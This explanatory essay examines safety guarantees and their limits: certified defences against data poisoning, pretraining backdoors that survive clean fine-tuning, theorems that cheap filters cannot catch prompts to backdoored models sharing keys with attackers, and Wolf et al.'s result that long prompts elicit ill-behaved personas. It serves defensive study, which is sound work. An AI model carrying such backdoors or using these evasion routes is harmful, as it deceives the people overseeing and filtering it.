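A limit on the number of bad examples doesn't describe a supplier who corrupts everything they deliver. If the shop buys 5,000 examples from such a supplier and spreads them over 100 parts, the supplier can probably influence every vote. The shop could instead make each supplier's data a separate part. The same proof then applies to bad suppliers rather than bad examples, so a unanimous vote of five models withstands two corrupt ones. This requires each supplier to provide enough data to train a useful model.

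### If the starting model is already poisoned

Each of Ghitu and Wicker's two experiments certifies one stage of training and takes the starting model as given. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that poisoning an earlier stage can reduce the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs in a later one. They poisoned 0.5% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Clean preference training afterwards reduced the attack's success to almost nothing, but when they also poisoned 1% of the preference data, the attack succeeded nearly every time. Poisoning the preference data alone required 2% for the same result.

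A developer that controls both fine-tuning and preference training could extend the guarantee to both stages by training each model on its own part of the fine-tuning data and its own part of the preference data. A bad example in either stage could then change only one model's vote, and the certificate would hold up to a fixed total of bad examples across both stages.

This doesn't help if the common starting model contains a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and then trained the model into an agent with clean data. Given 32 attempts per prompt, their largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the prompts with the trigger, and almost never for prompts without it. If the shop fine-tuned 500 copies of such a model, all 500 might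 vote for the attacker's command. The certificate would then be as strong as possible, and it would be correct, because a few bad fine-tuning examples couldn't change that answer.

To cover pretraining as well, a developer would have to split the pretraining data. They would need at least 501 parts to withstand the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The largest model in those experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, so each part would contain about 519 million. At the experiments' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

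## Which guarantees are impossible?

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor in the starting model might put a filter around the finished one and hope that it catches whatever went wrong in training. Several theorems state that guarantees of this kind are impossible, but it is easy to read too much into them. Compare two claims:

- For some chatbots, no cheap filter stops every jailbreak.
- For every chatbot, no cheap filter stops every jailbreak.

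The claim about every chatbot is false. If the furniture shop's chatbot can only choose among 200 staff-approved replies, nobody can jailbreak it, even without a filter. The claim about some chatbots can still be true, and it matters to a company that wants to sell one filter for any chatbot.

### Programs that nobody can clear

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to AI agents that write programs. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run, relying only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. A program is safe if it never performs a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

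Suppose an agent writes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and empties the shop's bank account if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A test run of a million steps finds nothing wrong, but nobody can currently certify the program.

A gatekeeper that rejects every program it can't clear never approves an unsafe one, although it will reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. A guarantee is also possible if it covers only a limited number of steps, because anyone can check what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case.

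The shop's refund guarantee remains possible for a different reason. The payment code blocks a forbidden payment when a program attempts it, without predicting what the program will do.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

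The theorem doesn't support everything in the announcement. For a prompt x that the policy blocks, Vassilev considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits". For large n, this is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, but no checker can prove it for any of them. This result is about how briefly a computer can describe a prompt, and it doesn't show that a filter will mistake a harmful prompt for a harmless one.

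A chatbot that refuses everything shows the gap. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet no prompt gets past its single rule. Even without the theorem, it is sensible to follow NIST's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

Other impossibility results also depend on their assumptions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that Glukhov and colleagues had already used a theorem related to Turing's to show that, when outputs describe programs, no algorithm can always decide which ones are permissible. An algorithm can always check a simpler rule, such as a 500-word limit on answers. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no continuous defence wrapped around a model can eliminate all failures while preserving usefulness. Continuity roughly means that nearly identical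 prompts get nearly identical treatment. A filter that rejects one prompt and passes a nearly identical one unchanged doesn't obviously satisfy that condition.

### Filters much cheaper than the model

The most important results for filters come from Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to a separate language model. The filter's designers may query the model during development, but the filter must run significantly faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, so it can't just reject everything.

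Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of adversarial prompts with these properties:

- The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful answers.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.
- On innocent prompts, the model almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

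If a filter that uses little compute accepts 95% of the innocent prompts, it must also accept close to 95% of the adversarial ones. Testing the model on innocent prompts would probably not reveal the problem. A single model of this kind defeats all such filters, even those designed specifically for it.

Like proofs about encryption, the proof relies on a hardness assumption, in this case that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve it, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have candidate puzzles but no proof that they are secure.

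"Significantly faster" has a technical meaning here. If the model can spend about t steps on each token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than

t^c

steps, where c is some constant below 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. Suppose t is a trillion. If c is 0.9, the limit is about 63 billion steps, and a filter a hundred times cheaper than the model falls below it. If c is 0.5, the limit is a million steps, so the theorem says nothing about that filter. These figures only illustrate the gap, since the theorem describes what happens as t grows.

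Ball and colleagues point out that real filters are much smaller than the models they protect, citing the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as an example. They conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't rule out a filter that uses a tenth of the model's compute or prove that a filter using as much compute as the model would work.

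The requirement of varied prompts also matters, because if the shop accepts only 50 fixed questions, a filter can check each message against the list, and no adversarial prompt can get through by resembling an innocent one.

In another version of the result, the attacker and the model share a secret key. Then even a filter that runs longer than the model fails because it doesn't have the key, provided its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Someone who can inspect the model's parameters might find the key, which is one reason Ball and colleagues want auditors to have access to the parameters.

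### When nobody can compute the harm

An output filter can fail even though it checks both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that for every model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful under some measure of harm, but no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the original model's ordinary ones. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

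The result assumes that neither the filter nor the model has access to the measure of harm, which may take far more computation than either can perform. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. They are concerned with answers whose effects are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients.

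The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee against refunds above the recorded price, since a few lines of code can compare the refund with the price. It does apply if a shop wants to block every answer that might eventually hurt somebody but doesn't specify how to identify those answers.

### Are the models too contrived?

An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concedes that its proof relies on contrived model behaviour, which no developer trains a chatbot to have. But it argues that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. It gives the example of a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

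Some evidence suggests that the gap between filter and model matters in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers inspired by the theorem exploited this gap to get forbidden information from several commercial chatbots. But a successful attack on today's filters doesn't show that every low-compute filter must fail for those chatbots. The headline's "always" is also too strong, because the theorem only establishes that some models have holes that no low-compute filter can close.

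A better defence of the theorem is that a filter may come from an outsider, such as a regulator or a security company, who can't inspect the model. The outsider can't tell whether the model is an ordinary one or one like those in the proof, so a single bad model is enough to rule out a guarantee about all models.

Villa and colleagues object to the result on output filters. In their reading, the model passes messages to the measure of harm through a channel that the filter can't detect. They argue that such a model violates completeness, their requirement for a system that nobody is attacking.

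They are right that the model fails this requirement. The model in the prompt result fails it too, because their definition of completeness also covers prompts from the adversarial source. But this doesn't help a shop decide whether its own chatbot is complete. Tests on innocent prompts would almost never expose the bad model, so the shop would have to assume completeness.

The objection and the theorem both lead to the conclusion that a general guarantee for a filter that uses little compute and sits outside the model has to assume something about the model. That assumption belongs in H.

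### A prompt that is long enough

A different theorem concerns the language model itself, without any filter. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the ill-behaved and well-behaved components give to a text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved one before anybody writes a prompt. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

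α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved component can outweigh a tiny α. Suppose α is two in a billion and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component by e⁵, or about 148. The odds are about even after four sentences and about 150 to 1 after five.

To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume that the ill-behaved component has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. They also assume that the two components stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved one raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. Then some prompt of about

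(log 1/α + log 1/δ + log 4) / β

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + δ, for any δ above zero. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer reduces α, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

Two common defences also only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log n / β more sentences, or about 1.4 when n is 1,000 and β is 5. If the developer adds a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, then under some further assumptions, the attack prompt length that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

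Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20 for Llama models. With a δ of 0.1, the formula gives lengths of two to seven sentences. They predicted that the behaviour of Llama 2 13B, an older chat model, would change after about three sentences, and in a test it changed at a similar length.

### Does every model have an ill-behaved component?

According to the paper's abstract, the result holds, within the paper's framework, for any behaviour that has a finite probability, but the theorem's assumptions are considerably more restrictive. For example, a chatbot might ignore its prompt and make each sentence rude with a probability of one in a million, independently of the rest. Rudeness then has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because this chatbot has no persistently rude component. Such a component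 would produce n rude sentences in a row, which the chatbot does with probability 10^(−6n). The component's weight can't exceed that for any n, so it must be zero.

The assumption is plausible for real chatbots, because they respond to their prompts and many jailbreaks work by getting them to adopt a persona. But Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components from a real model, so they used models with extra training on one behaviour as substitutes. They studied agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not dangerous instructions. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while a person who wants instructions for a weapon needs a long and correct answer.

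Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts might serve as a guardrail in theory. But the formula gives a length at which some prompt works, and shorter prompts may work too. The theorem would not apply to a chatbot with a limit below that length, but this would not prove that the chatbot is safe. A limit of two to seven sentences would also prevent many customers from explaining their problem.

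### Why limits on outputs can still hold

The theorem does not contradict VALID, which limits the probability of particular texts for every prompt. VALID adds a rule that rejects answers, and its limit applies to the model and rule combined, not to the model alone. A long prompt may well make the model propose a love poem, but the rule can then reject it.

Even if the theorem applied to the combined system, both results could be true, because VALID's certificates limit each wording separately, while Wolf and colleagues consider a whole kind of behaviour.

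The theorem does allow a system with a limit on the total probability of negative-scoring sentences, but that system must differ from the mixture that Wolf and colleagues describe. Suppose somebody proved that, whatever the prompt, the chance of a sentence with a negative score is at most 1%. The average score could then never fall below −0.01. If γ were −0.5, the ill-behaved component that the theorem assumes would let some prompt bring the average close to −0.5 or lower, so this system can't contain such a component.

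### What a guarantee has to mention

Each theorem points to something that a guarantee must state, and most also leave a way to avoid the impossibility:

| Impossible in general | What the guarantee has to mention | A way around the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every safe program and no unsafe one | A time limit, or the safe programs it may reject | Block forbidden actions when they occur |
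| Filtering prompts for any model with a much cheaper filter | The filter's computing power relative to the model's | Accept only a fixed list of questions |
| Filtering prompts for a model that shares a secret with the attacker | What the defender knows about the model's internals | Show that the model holds no such secret |
| Filtering outputs for any measure of harm | How somebody can compute the harm | Choose a bad event that code can check |
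| Keeping a model with a persistent ill-behaved component safe for prompts of any length | The longest prompt allowed | Prove a limit on outputs that holds for every prompt |

A company that has never seen the shop's chatbot can still guarantee that its filter rejects every message longer than 200 tokens, or every answer that contains a web link. To guarantee that no message the filter lets through will lead to a harmful answer, the company has to say which chatbots the guarantee covers.
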